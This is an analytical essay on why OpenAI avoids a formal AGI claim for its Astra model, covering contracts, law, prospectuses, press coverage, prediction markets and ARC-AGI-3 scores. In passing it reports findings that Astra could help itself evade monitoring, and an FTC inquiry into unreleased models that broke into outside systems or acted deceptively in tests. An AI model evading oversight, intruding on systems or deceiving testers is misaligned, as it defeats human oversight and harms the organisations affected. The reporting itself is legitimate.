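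OpenAI also chooses the tests and the pass marks. In one of its tests for Critical biological ability, a model must predict how well certain bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set the pass mark at 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that choosing it was difficult. Astra's best score was 0.45, so a slightly different mark would have made no difference, but the choice of mark could decide the designation of a model that scored closer to it.

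The law now slightly limits companies' freedom to revise their thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and justify any material change. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. OpenAI can still revise its thresholds, but it must disclose and justify material changes. The act places no similar duties on companies when they talk about AGI.

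### No public authority certifies AGI

Governments reviewed Astra, but not to decide whether it was AGI. According to Constantin, Brockman told reporters that the US government had found nothing to change in its review. The review was voluntary, and its framework expressly disclaims preclearance, so companies don't need the government's permission to release a model. The lack of objections was therefore not an approval of Astra, let alone support for Brockman's view of AGI.

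Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. Constantin points out that the Commission can begin its own evaluations only once a model is on the market. The Commission can also place a model in the act's official category for the most powerful models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The main standard is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This compares AI systems with each other rather than with people, so a model could qualify while falling far short of the Charter's definition of AGI.

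Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how easily people could monitor Astra, which is a much narrower question than whether a system is AGI. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time, did not finish testing Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. A well-funded institution could check a cybersecurity designation by repeating the attacks. To check a claim of AGI, it would first need a definition, which the AI Act doesn't provide. The expert panel in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft was the closest anyone has come to creating an official judge of AGI, but it would have ruled only for the purposes of a private contract.

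## Why a company might avoid a formal claim

OpenAI does make formal claims about its models, such as its "Critical" designation of Astra, but it hasn't officially explained why it makes none about AGI. The closest to an explanation is Brockman's remark at the Astra briefing that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "gray, fuzzy thing". This gives some direct support to two possible reasons, the old contract and the lack of a clear definition. People also suggest legal exposure, hostile regulators and voters, and a wish to save the milestone for later, but they infer these reasons from what a company in OpenAI's position stands to lose.

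OpenAI's president told reporters "we're there," but the company left any such claim out of its launch documents. Some of the proposed reasons would explain complete silence, but not why its president made the claim to reporters.

### The contract with Microsoft

Before April 2026, under a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, declaring AGI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute a declaration, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power, so a careful board might have put off declaring AGI even if it thought it had the technology. But the clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare, because it could have stopped sharing revenue if the expert panel agreed. Outsiders don't know how much OpenAI feared a dispute, so they can't tell whether the clause discouraged a declaration overall.

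In its April announcement, OpenAI said the companies had changed the agreement for "flexibility, certainty" and "greater predictability". It didn't mention AGI, but payments that might stop whenever a panel reached a verdict are hard to plan around. Any connection between the companies' stated wish for certainty and what OpenAI's leaders said about AGI is a guess.

The amendment is also a rough test of the contract explanation. It removed the trigger on 27 April, and about four months later Brockman made a personal claim, but the company made no formal one. If OpenAI believed it had AGI and only the clause was holding it back, it would have been expected to declare AGI by then. Either something else was also holding it back, or it didn't believe it had AGI.

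The test can't show that the clause never mattered. The clause may have kept OpenAI quiet in 2025, and OpenAI may have had a different reason since then. The test also can't show that the amendment freed Brockman to speak, because OpenAI had a much stronger model in September than in April. Altman told Forbes "basically have built AGI" while the clause was still in force. He quickly retracted the remark and gave a reason other than Microsoft, though Microsoft may still have played a part.

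Google DeepMind has no known contract like OpenAI's with Microsoft, and it hasn't declared AGI either. The comparison is weak, though, because Hassabis thinks AGI is still to come.

### The lack of an agreed definition

One reason to avoid a formal claim is that competent people disagree about the standard for AGI, because they want to use it for different things. OpenAI's leaders have given this reason themselves, Brockman at the briefing and Altman repeatedly since 2025, and it is better than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI truthfully declared that Astra met the Charter's definition. A reader with Hassabis's definition in mind would conclude that Astra could do almost any cognitive task a person can, and might well be wrong. Stating the definition in the announcement wouldn't help much, since most people would see only a headline. OpenAI would mislead fewer people by reporting what the model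 can do without calling it AGI.

Someone with nothing to sell can hold this view, as Johnson, the Sydney researcher, does.

OpenAI has less right to make this argument than she does. It published a definition of AGI in 2018 and could say whether Astra meets it, even if others define the term differently. It also applied its "Critical" threshold without settling how many systems count as "many". And if the term is too vague for a company to use responsibly, OpenAI's president should not have used it at a product launch without defining it.

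A defender of OpenAI could reply that people need less precision in conversation than in a signed document. I can call a friend rich without having a figure in mind, but a bank that certifies his wealth needs one. That seems right, and it makes the lack of a definition one of the few reasons that fit both a personal claim and official silence. But OpenAI's critics could then ask why the company doesn't settle on a precise definition, since Google DeepMind's researchers have at least proposed a way to measure AGI and OpenAI hasn't even chosen between its own two definitions.

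### Legal exposure

The legal argument is that someone can prove a specific claim false and sue over it. Vague praise is much safer because US courts often treat it as puffery, which is too vague to be proven false. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore rather have Brockman welcome everyone to an "AGI era" than have the company certify that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

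In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), Pizza Hut sued Papa John's for false advertising over its slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but thought it became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's also ran advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with its rivals'. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

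"Welcome to the AGI era" is a slogan of the same kind. But if OpenAI printed it above a chart comparing Astra with accountants and lawyers, a court might read it as a claim about how they compare.

The pizza case also exposes a gap in the legal argument. The risk comes from making a definite claim, and a formal claim can be vague. A signed statement reading "We have achieved AGI", with no definition, might be puffery. OpenAI would have more trouble than most companies arguing that, however, because a plaintiff could quote the definition of AGI in its Charter.

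The words "I think" also make a difference in statements to investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when an opinion in a share-offering document can be untrue. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival had released a sharper one a month earlier, the statement would be false, even if she didn't know about it. If she had said "I believe" and meant it, the statement would still be true, but she could mislead investors by leaving out facts that undercut her opinion.

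Brockman's "For me personally, I do think we're there" is phrased as a personal opinion, which is safer than a formal claim. OpenAI also published Astra's weaker results that day, including its failure to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which would make it harder to argue that he had hidden unfavorable evidence. Nothing on record suggests that a lawyer chose his words, and people also say "for me personally" when they are unsure.

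US authorities pursue companies for exaggerating what their AI can do. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence.

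The FTC expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, and in its view DoNotPay lacked evidence for a claim about one profession. By the same standard, a company that claimed to have met the Charter's definition of AGI would need evidence about most of the economy.

Authorities have also acted against false claims about AI made to investors. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) obtained $400,000 in penalties from two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. A year later federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand. Nate was a private company, so such rules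 can apply to OpenAI even before it lists its shares.

But these cases were about plain facts, such as whether a company used AI at all. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that a very capable model isn't AGI. The risk of a lawsuit is a good reason not to claim that Astra meets the Charter's definition, but a weaker reason to avoid the term "AGI".

### What companies tell shareholders

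If legal exposure shapes how companies talk about AGI, their language should be more cautious in documents that carry more liability. A share prospectus is the best place to check, because under US law people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed for its public offering with a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with the most legal weight. On the cover, the company gives its public-benefit purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, and doesn't mention AGI. "Advanced AI" is vaguer than "powerful AI", the term Anthropic described to the White House in 2025.

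This pattern fits the legal argument, but it also has an innocent explanation. The phrase comes from the company's certificate of incorporation, and companies usually write such documents broadly to avoid having to amend them. Anthropic's leaders also avoided "AGI" long before they wrote a prospectus. Amodei has said he dislikes the word, which is enough to explain this without a legal motive.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence. "Frontier" compares a model with other models, so a company can conveniently use the word in a prospectus without claiming that its models match people at anything in particular.

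The difference between what leaders say and what companies file is clearer when the subject is danger. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) recalls Amodei's warning in September that AI could, within six to twelve months, be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. In the passage she sets beside it, the company gives no deadline and does not mention the internet, saying only that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus wording she quotes, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", includes no number.

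Readers disagreed about how candid the prospectus was. Mills thought it unusually candid and called its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. They run to about 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound "as much as possible like a normal company". Both seem right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz with the way its own people talk.

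SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, shows the same difference. Musk spent weeks promoting data centres in space and settlements on the Moon and Mars, but according to RTÉ, the company then warned in its filing that these plans relied on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable.

A prospectus is good evidence of what a company will not claim, but weaker evidence of what its leaders fear. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic could once talk about existential risk with little consequence, whereas risk factors are legal representations made under liability. That is a fair point about claims of success, but liability also pushes a company to warn too much, because a warning about something that never happens does it little harm, while a missing warning may do it a great deal. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end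 of the world?* included a joke version of such a risk factor, which said the products might bring about "the collapse of civilization", and the real one was fairly similar.

Omissions can also cause trouble. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a shareholder group's complaint to the SEC that SpaceX hadn't mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders. If a company's leaders believed they had built AGI and that this would change the value of its shares, their lawyers would have to consider whether the prospectus could leave it out.

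OpenAI may soon face this question. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post, that the company had also filed for an offering by June and that people now expect it to list in 2027. Its draft filing is confidential, so outsiders can't compare it with what Brockman told reporters. Companies preparing to sell shares must also be careful about publicity that might increase demand for the shares. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 listing, Google added the interview to its prospectus and so became liable for it. OpenAI was apparently also preparing to sell shares when Brockman made his remarks, which is some evidence that fear of securities law didn't determine what he said, though it may still have determined what the company published.

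### Regulators and public hostility

One argument is that OpenAI keeps its official language modest to avoid stricter rules and more public anger. A company that says it has built a machine better than people at most work invites questions from officials about what will happen to workers, and from voters about why anyone allowed it.

Public anger about AI is real. Bloomberg headlined a June article on the industry *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). On the day of Astra's launch, Siegler warned that proclamations about AGI would not help with the growing backlash against AI. He worried partly that people who hear AGI has arrived will expect the world to change overnight, then be disappointed that computers still can't handle tasks such as arranging his mother's trip home from the airport.

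But public hostility doesn't explain why OpenAI would avoid a *formal* claim in particular. Voters would see much the same headline from Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" whether or not the board had formally declared AGI. If OpenAI were mainly afraid of voters, it would have asked him not to say it.

Regulators are more likely to care about the difference between talk of an "AGI era" and a formal declaration. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and records of security incidents and safeguards. Her source, one unnamed person familiar with the inquiry, also said that the agency planned to make top executives testify about their products.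 An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and their consumer-protection purpose to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) but declined to comment further.

The request for marketing materials is relevant because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, but it doesn't show that the agency is interested in AGI. Its inquiry is mainly about incidents in which unreleased models broke into other organisations' systems or behaved deceptively in tests. I would guess that the word in OpenAI's launch post that now worries its lawyers most is "aligned", from "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". On the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety, not for exaggerating its intelligence.

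The FTC's inquiry can't have influenced the launch post unless OpenAI knew about it before the announcement. The FTC began the inquiry over the summer but didn't announce that it was investigating the two companies until nearly a month after Astra's release, about two weeks before the subpoenas. The inquiry could easily make OpenAI more careful now, though.

A broader difficulty is that OpenAI has told regulators more alarming things than "this is AGI". Two days before a launch, it formally declared that Astra could carry out cyberattacks at OpenAI's highest level of danger, which would be a strange thing to publish if it were trying to avoid official attention. However, OpenAI's own framework committed it to assessing that danger, and nothing commits it to assessing AGI. A company may accept attention it can't avoid and still choose not to invite more.

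### A milestone that can be announced only once

A company can announce that it has reached AGI first only once, so if OpenAI had declared Astra to be AGI, it couldn't have made the same announcement about a stronger model. If the claim had then looked wrong, people would have been less likely to believe the next one. OpenAI therefore had reason to wait for a system that left less room for argument. It published a system card for GPT-6.2 in November, so Astra would have been superseded within three months of the declaration.

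None of OpenAI's leaders has given this reason in public. If being first is so valuable, a company also has a reason not to wait, because a rival could claim AGI before it does. Companies can also invent new milestones. Zuckerberg named Meta's AI division after superintelligence in 2025, although no one at Meta had declared AGI.

The argument fits Brockman's actual words better than it fits a declaration. An era has no fixed first day, so OpenAI can welcome people to it at one launch and say at the next that it is well under way. The company gets some of the attention a declaration would bring and can still make one later. This doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI planned it.

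### Why executives talk about AGI at all

All the pressures described so far encourage companies to say less about AGI. But talking about it may help a company raise money, hire researchers, win customers and get news coverage. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

Franzen and Fried both put "Welcome to the AGI era" in their headlines, as Siegler had predicted everyone would. But the attention may have hurt OpenAI, since Siegler also thought the declaration undercut the company's actual work.

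Companies can evidently raise money with big promises that don't include the term "AGI". Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, though its chief executive dislikes the term. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, which is at least as ambitious as building AGI. Still, an investor who expects AGI should pay more for a share in the company that builds it, and Amazon's reported interest in making $35 billion depend partly on AGI suggests that investors take the idea seriously.

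The same is largely true of customers and staff. Altman offered buyers "genius-level employees" without calling them AGI. The State of AI mentions a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, so talk of danger can recruit people too. Some critics go further and accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg describes as hyping its products as so good that they're bad. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel made a related complaint about critics of technology, coining the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and only adds that the product is frightening.

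Sociologists have studied promises of this kind for decades. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, described in *Promising Technology* (1993) how a promise can turn into an obligation. Engineers promise that something will be possible, and sponsors give them money and time to work on it. Once enough people accept the promise, the engineers have to deliver, and competitors feel they must join in or fall behind. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown and colleagues argued more generally that expectations help create the future they describe by attracting investment and coordinating people's work.

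On this account, AGI is most useful to a company while it is near but hasn't arrived. People can check a claim that AGI exists today but not a promise that it will arrive next year, so a company has a non-legal reason to avoid declaring it. This explanation fits years of statements that AGI was close. It fits "we're there" less well, unless companies are now promising superintelligence instead.

Other scholars object to how the promise of AGI affects research and politics. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus about what researchers are trying to build. It also describes a "goal lottery", in which incentives and luck decide which goals the field adopts, whatever their merits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *Artificial Power*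 (2025) that companies use the prospect of AGI to dismiss objections, since almost any present drawback looks small beside a machine that will supposedly solve everything.

These arguments are mostly about effects and don't require anyone to be lying, which matters because the best reply to the critics is that many executives believe what they say. Legg put "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of DeepMind's business plan in 2010, when most AI researchers thought the idea disreputable and he could have chosen a more respectable pitch. OpenAI's founders talked about AGI years before they had a product to sell. But a business plan is a document for raising money, so Legg's example also supports the sociologists. He seems to have both believed in AGI and used it to raise money.

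Under *Omnicare*, an executive who says "I think we're there" without believing it has made a false statement about what he believes, regardless of what the system can do. Brockman's remarks in April and September are consistent with his having expected AGI and believing he was now seeing it.

OpenAI may also have held back simply because, as a company, it doesn't think it has AGI, or because its leaders don't agree. Five weeks before the launch, Altman was still naming abilities that OpenAI's best public model lacked. Brockman could give his personal opinion without anyone's consent, but a formal declaration would presumably have needed Altman's consent, and perhaps the board's. People who disagree about a vague word can work together for years without settling it, as long as they don't have to agree on a formal statement.

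## How the press and prediction markets classify such statements

Brockman didn't need anyone's consent to give his opinion on AGI, but reporters had to decide whether to attribute it to him or to OpenAI. Headlines have little room for a qualifier like "for me personally". Some outlets reported that OpenAI had claimed AGI, some that Brockman believed OpenAI had it, and some that OpenAI was not officially claiming it. Prediction markets face the same choice with money at stake, so their rules have to specify in advance which words count and who must say them.

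### One briefing, several claims

The third version depends on Brockman's answer when asked about a formal declaration. Android Authority reported the exchange, and Siegler relayed The New Stack's account of it. Fried, Forlini and Constantin didn't mention the exchange.

Several outlets attributed the claim to Brockman, including TechRepublic in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The article says he "didn't mince words", but the remarks it quotes next are hedged with "for me personally" and "not unreasonable to feel".

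Others attributed the statement to the company. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) and Ynetnews' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, says it may have reached human-level AI* did so in their headlines. The strongest versions came from outlets further from the briefing. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published *OpenAI объявила о начале эры общего искусственного интеллекта* (2026) less than six hours after the first English stories. Kagi News' digest *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) appeared three days after the launch.

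| Report | Speaker | Verb | Claim | Did a personal view become the company's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic, headline | Brockman | says | the "AGI Era" has arrived | no |
| Constantin, headline | Brockman | says | AGI has arrived | no, but "personally" is gone |
| Fried, headline | OpenAI | says | "Welcome to the AGI era" | arguably |
| International Business Times, headline | OpenAI | says | Astra marks the beginning of the "AGI Era" | arguably |
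| Ynetnews, headline | OpenAI | says | it may have reached human-level AI | yes |
| Franzen, opening line | the company | says | Astra likely marks the onset of AGI | yes |
| RIA Novosti, opening line | OpenAI | stated | Astra reached the level of AGI | yes |
| Kagi News, opening line | OpenAI | said | Astra had crossed the AGI threshold | yes |

The two "arguably" entries are about the slogan. Attributing it to OpenAI isn't clearly wrong, because OpenAI was the host and "welcome" is what a host says.

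Some outlets also made the claim itself stronger. RIA Novosti left out Brockman's "might" and presented Astra as having definitely reached AGI. Kagi News added the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which Brockman hadn't cited, so its opening line reads like a formal declaration.

RIA Novosti credited Business Insider for the company's supposed statement. Sina's Chinese-language article *GPT-6发布，OpenAI总裁布罗克曼自信放话“欢迎来到AGI时代* (2026) also credited Business Insider, and reported that OpenAI "announced" that Astra had reached the industry's most sought-after milestone. The attribution to the company may have started at Business Insider, or both outlets may have introduced it when retelling the story. Either way, the two reports are not independent. RIA Novosti's Russian translation also made Brockman's claim firmer, changing "we're there" to "we have already reached the goal".

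Many of these articles are more accurate than their headlines. Editors often write the headlines, and many people read only those. Fried wrote that Brockman "personally believes" OpenAI has reached AGI, under a headline that quotes OpenAI. The title in the browser tab attributes to OpenAI the statement that Astra "may represent AGI". *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*, a newspaper story carried by the aggregator AInauten, attributes the claim to the company in its headline and to the company's president in its first sentence.

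Ynetnews reported that Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there" when asked directly whether he believed OpenAI had already reached AGI. If that's right, "we" meant OpenAI and "there" meant AGI, which isn't clear from the quotation alone. The reporter would also have been asking for his belief, so "personally" may have been a natural way to answer rather than a careful legal reservation.

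Press reports also changed definitions of AGI. Forlini wrote that OpenAI once defined it as a system able to do "all economically valuable work" as well as people or better. Her version is harder to meet than the Charter's, which has "most" instead of "all", but it is also easier because the Charter requires AI to outperform people, not just match them.

### What the contracts require

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. If a "Yes" contract costs 12 cents, traders are treating the event as roughly 12% likely. Two of the largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, have offered contracts on announcements of AGI.

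One of Kalshi's contracts covers any company. The page *When will any company achieve AGI?* from Solflare, a digital wallet that lists the contract, reproduces the rules. A company must officially and explicitly announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't qualify. Kalshi verifies the outcome using the company, US securities filings and 19 news organisations, including Axios and The Washington Post. People who work for these sources can't trade the contract, a sensible restriction because a reporter's wording could affect the result.

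The Kalshi rule is easy to apply because it depends on wording, but it gives odd results when taken literally. If OpenAI published a post that said only "Astra is AGI", the post would contain none of the four verbs, though Kalshi would probably accept it. RIA Novosti's phrase, that Astra "reached the level of AGI", resembles both "reached", which counts, and "AGI-level", which doesn't. The rule also doesn't require the company to define AGI or to be right, so a start-up seeking attention could settle the contract with a false claim, provided that at least two of the listed business news outlets covered its finances or corporate profile.

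Kalshi's other contract covers only OpenAI. The version Solflare reproduces, titled *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI". The wording is looser and omits the list of excluded phrases, but OpenAI is the only accepted source, so newspaper reports cannot be used to verify the result.

Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. This wording appears in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) and on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades. The main source for deciding the outcome is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but Polymarket will also use "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket graded the rules C for clarity, partly because they list several sources without saying which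 takes precedence if they disagree. This became a practical problem after the Astra launch, when OpenAI's launch post made no claim to AGI but several news outlets reported that the company had made one.

Polymarket uses a system called UMA to settle such questions. An approved user proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody disputes it in time. A dispute can end in a vote by holders of UMA's digital token. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, traders usually assume they know what a market is meant to cover until a dispute arises, and Polymarket then issues clarifications of its scope. The guide adds that before July 2025 a small group of UMA members had disproportionate influence over how rules were interpreted. A trader betting on an unclear remark is also betting on how other people will interpret the rules.

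Smaller forecasting sites have tried other wording. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at ... or claim to have AGI*, a play-money market for 2025, accepted a hint, but its author defined a hint narrowly as OpenAI excluding a particular system from Microsoft's licence while the partnership otherwise stayed much the same. Brockman's remarks would not have counted because they were not a contractual act, even though most people would call them hints. Metaculus, where people make forecasts without buying contracts, settled its question *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* as No.

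### Brockman's words under the rules

The table applies the two main rules to what Brockman told reporters. The verdicts are readings of the text, not rulings by the exchanges.

| What Brockman said | Kalshi, any company | Polymarket, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| It is "not unreasonable to feel" that we are in the AGI era | No: describes a feeling about a period | No: announces no creation of AGI |
| It is "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI model | No: accepts what others may say | No, for the same reason |
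| People will date AGI to "about this time", perhaps to "this model" | No: a forecast | Probably no: implies that AGI exists, but as a guess |
| "For me personally, I do think we're there" | No: neither official nor explicit | Open to dispute, but probably no |
| Readers can decide whether Astra "qualifies for them" | No: leaves the question open | No, for the same reason |
| AGI is a "mission concept or spiritual concept" | No: claims no achievement | No, and it counts against reading the rest as an announcement |
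| "Welcome to the AGI era" | No: doesn't say who achieved what | Probably no: presupposes AGI without saying OpenAI created it |

Kalshi's OpenAI-only contract would probably reject all seven, since the only permitted source is OpenAI and its launch documents don't repeat any of them.

Kalshi's and Polymarket's rules treat "we're there" differently. The statement doesn't qualify under Kalshi's any-company rule, because a personal opinion isn't an official announcement and "there" isn't an explicit mention of AGI. Polymarket's rule doesn't require explicit wording. It also specifies who may speak, but doesn't require that person to be speaking in an official role. Brockman is OpenAI's president and was answering questions at its press briefing, so he is an official representative in any ordinary sense. A trader holding Yes could also cite Ynetnews' account of the question to argue that Brockman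 had said OpenAI had AGI.

A trader holding No could reply that a representative represents the company only when speaking for it, and that the speaker set that role aside by saying "for me personally." Saying what one thinks is also weaker than announcing something. No seems the better reading. If personal opinions counted, any senior employee allowed to talk to the press could settle the contract, and the word "official" would mean very little. The reports of a company claim don't justify Yes either, because the coverage was too divided to be a consensus.

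Altman is at least as official a representative as Brockman, but his hedged and quickly withdrawn remark to Forbes hadn't settled the Polymarket contract, which was still trading in June. His comments shortly before the Astra launch were even weaker. Information Age quotes him as suggesting that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and say "it's there". Being close to AGI isn't the same as having created it, and Kalshi's rule explicitly excludes "near-AGI".

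Jensen Huang's statements are harder to classify under the any-company contract, which covers Nvidia. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his post of 6 September as "AGI has arrived", but the post doesn't qualify because he was talking about OpenAI's model, and a company has to announce its own achievement. His podcast remark in March, "I think we've achieved AGI", is closer to Kalshi's wording than anything Brockman said. But "we" could have meant the whole industry, and a podcast answer is hardly an official announcement. The contract was still open in June, so Kalshi either didn't count his remark or opened the market after he made it.

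If Brockman had said "We have achieved AGI" at the briefing, without the personal qualification, the statement would probably have met Polymarket's rule. Kalshi would still have had to decide whether an answer to a reporter was an official announcement. A signed post from OpenAI with the same words would satisfy all three contracts, even if it didn't define AGI.

### What the prices meant

Polymarket traders thought an announcement was unlikely. Orrery, a site that tracks the market, recorded a price of 19 cents in late April and 14 cents on 18 May. ClearMarket listed it at 12% on 3 June. Kalshi's OpenAI-only contract priced an announcement before 2027 at 15% in early April. These prices were close to those Drew had reported in *When Will We Reach AGI*, where the two exchanges priced an OpenAI announcement in the coming year at 11% to 15%.

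Few people were trading, though. Orrery recorded $10 of trades in the 24 hours before its May reading. According to Struct, 504 traders had exchanged roughly $78,000 on the Polymarket contract from its start to about 11 June. The latest 25 entries on Struct's list covered six days and totaled less than $280. By comparison, a market about which company would have the best AI model at the end of June had attracted $1.82 million.

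Thin trading makes small price changes hard to interpret. The drop from 14 to 12 cents between May and June could reflect new information, or one person selling a few dollars' worth of contracts. In June, anyone certain that OpenAI would not declare AGI could have bought "No" at 88 cents to collect $1 at the end of the year, a return of about 14%. That is a high return for a safe bet, so either traders didn't think it was safe or the market was too small to attract professionals.

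Even with heavy trading, the market price would have reflected the chance of an announcement by OpenAI, not what its models could do. Suppose one trader sees a 60% chance that OpenAI will build AGI by the deadline, and a 20% chance that it will announce this if it does. Another trader puts those chances at 15% and 80%. If both ignore false announcements, both should value a $1 contract at 12 cents, although they disagree about how likely OpenAI is to build AGI. An observer could not tell from the price which of them was right.

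OpenAI's leaders also control the outcome, so people inside the company could know far more than other traders. Drew had reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on prediction markets with confidential information, and Kalshi's rules prohibit such trades. If insiders traded anyway, the price might better predict OpenAI's press releases, but it still wouldn't measure what the models can do.

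The titles of these contracts don't make clear that they are about announcements. Kalshi's "When will any company achieve AGI?" sounds like a question about technology, but under its rule a company only has to *announce* AGI, so a start-up's premature claim could be enough. In early June, its prices were 64% for before 2029, 71% for before 2030 and 73% for before 2031. Someone who saw only the title could easily misreport the first figure as the chance of AGI itself by the end of 2028. In early April, traders on the OpenAI-only contract put the chance of an announcement before 2030 at 44%. The dates and rules differ, so the gap between 44% and 71% is only a rough guide, but it suggests that traders thought another company might well claim AGI even if OpenAI didn't.

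Metaculus has a separate question about who will develop the first AGI, and its forecasters put Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 33%, Anthropic at 26% and OpenAI at about 22%. Resolving that question requires a definition of AGI and someone to judge whether it has been met, which the contracts about announcements can largely avoid.

The copies of the rules and prices at Solflare, ClearMarket and Struct predate the Astra launch, so they don't show whether prices jumped on 3 September, whether anyone proposed settling Polymarket's contract as Yes, or whether a dispute followed. Unless it has already settled, that contract covers any announcement OpenAI makes before the end of December.

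A price from after the briefing would also be ambiguous. If Yes had risen to 30 cents, traders might have thought that OpenAI was now more likely to make a formal declaration, or that UMA's voters would accept Brockman's "we're there" as one.

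## What tests can say about a claim to AGI

A prediction market pays out on what a company announces, so its price can't establish whether Astra is AGI. A test seems more promising because it measures something the model does. On launch day, Brockman posted that the ARC-AGI-3 test was "now saturated", meaning that the best scores were so near the top that it could no longer separate strong models.

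### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small, abstract, turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some games hidden so developers can't train models on them. ARC Prize (2026) still called the games "hard for today's AI" when it reported on a contest round that ended on 30 June, two months before Astra's release.

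OpenAI's launch post gives Astra a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and a much lower one, 62.7%. The foundation obtained both results itself on its semi-private games, but used a different harness, the software around the model, for each.

A model plays a game through a long series of requests. In each one, the harness sends the current state of the game and the model replies with a move. The foundation's Standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes down, so the rest of its reasoning is lost by the next request. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses the earlier parts of a conversation when it gets long.

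| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

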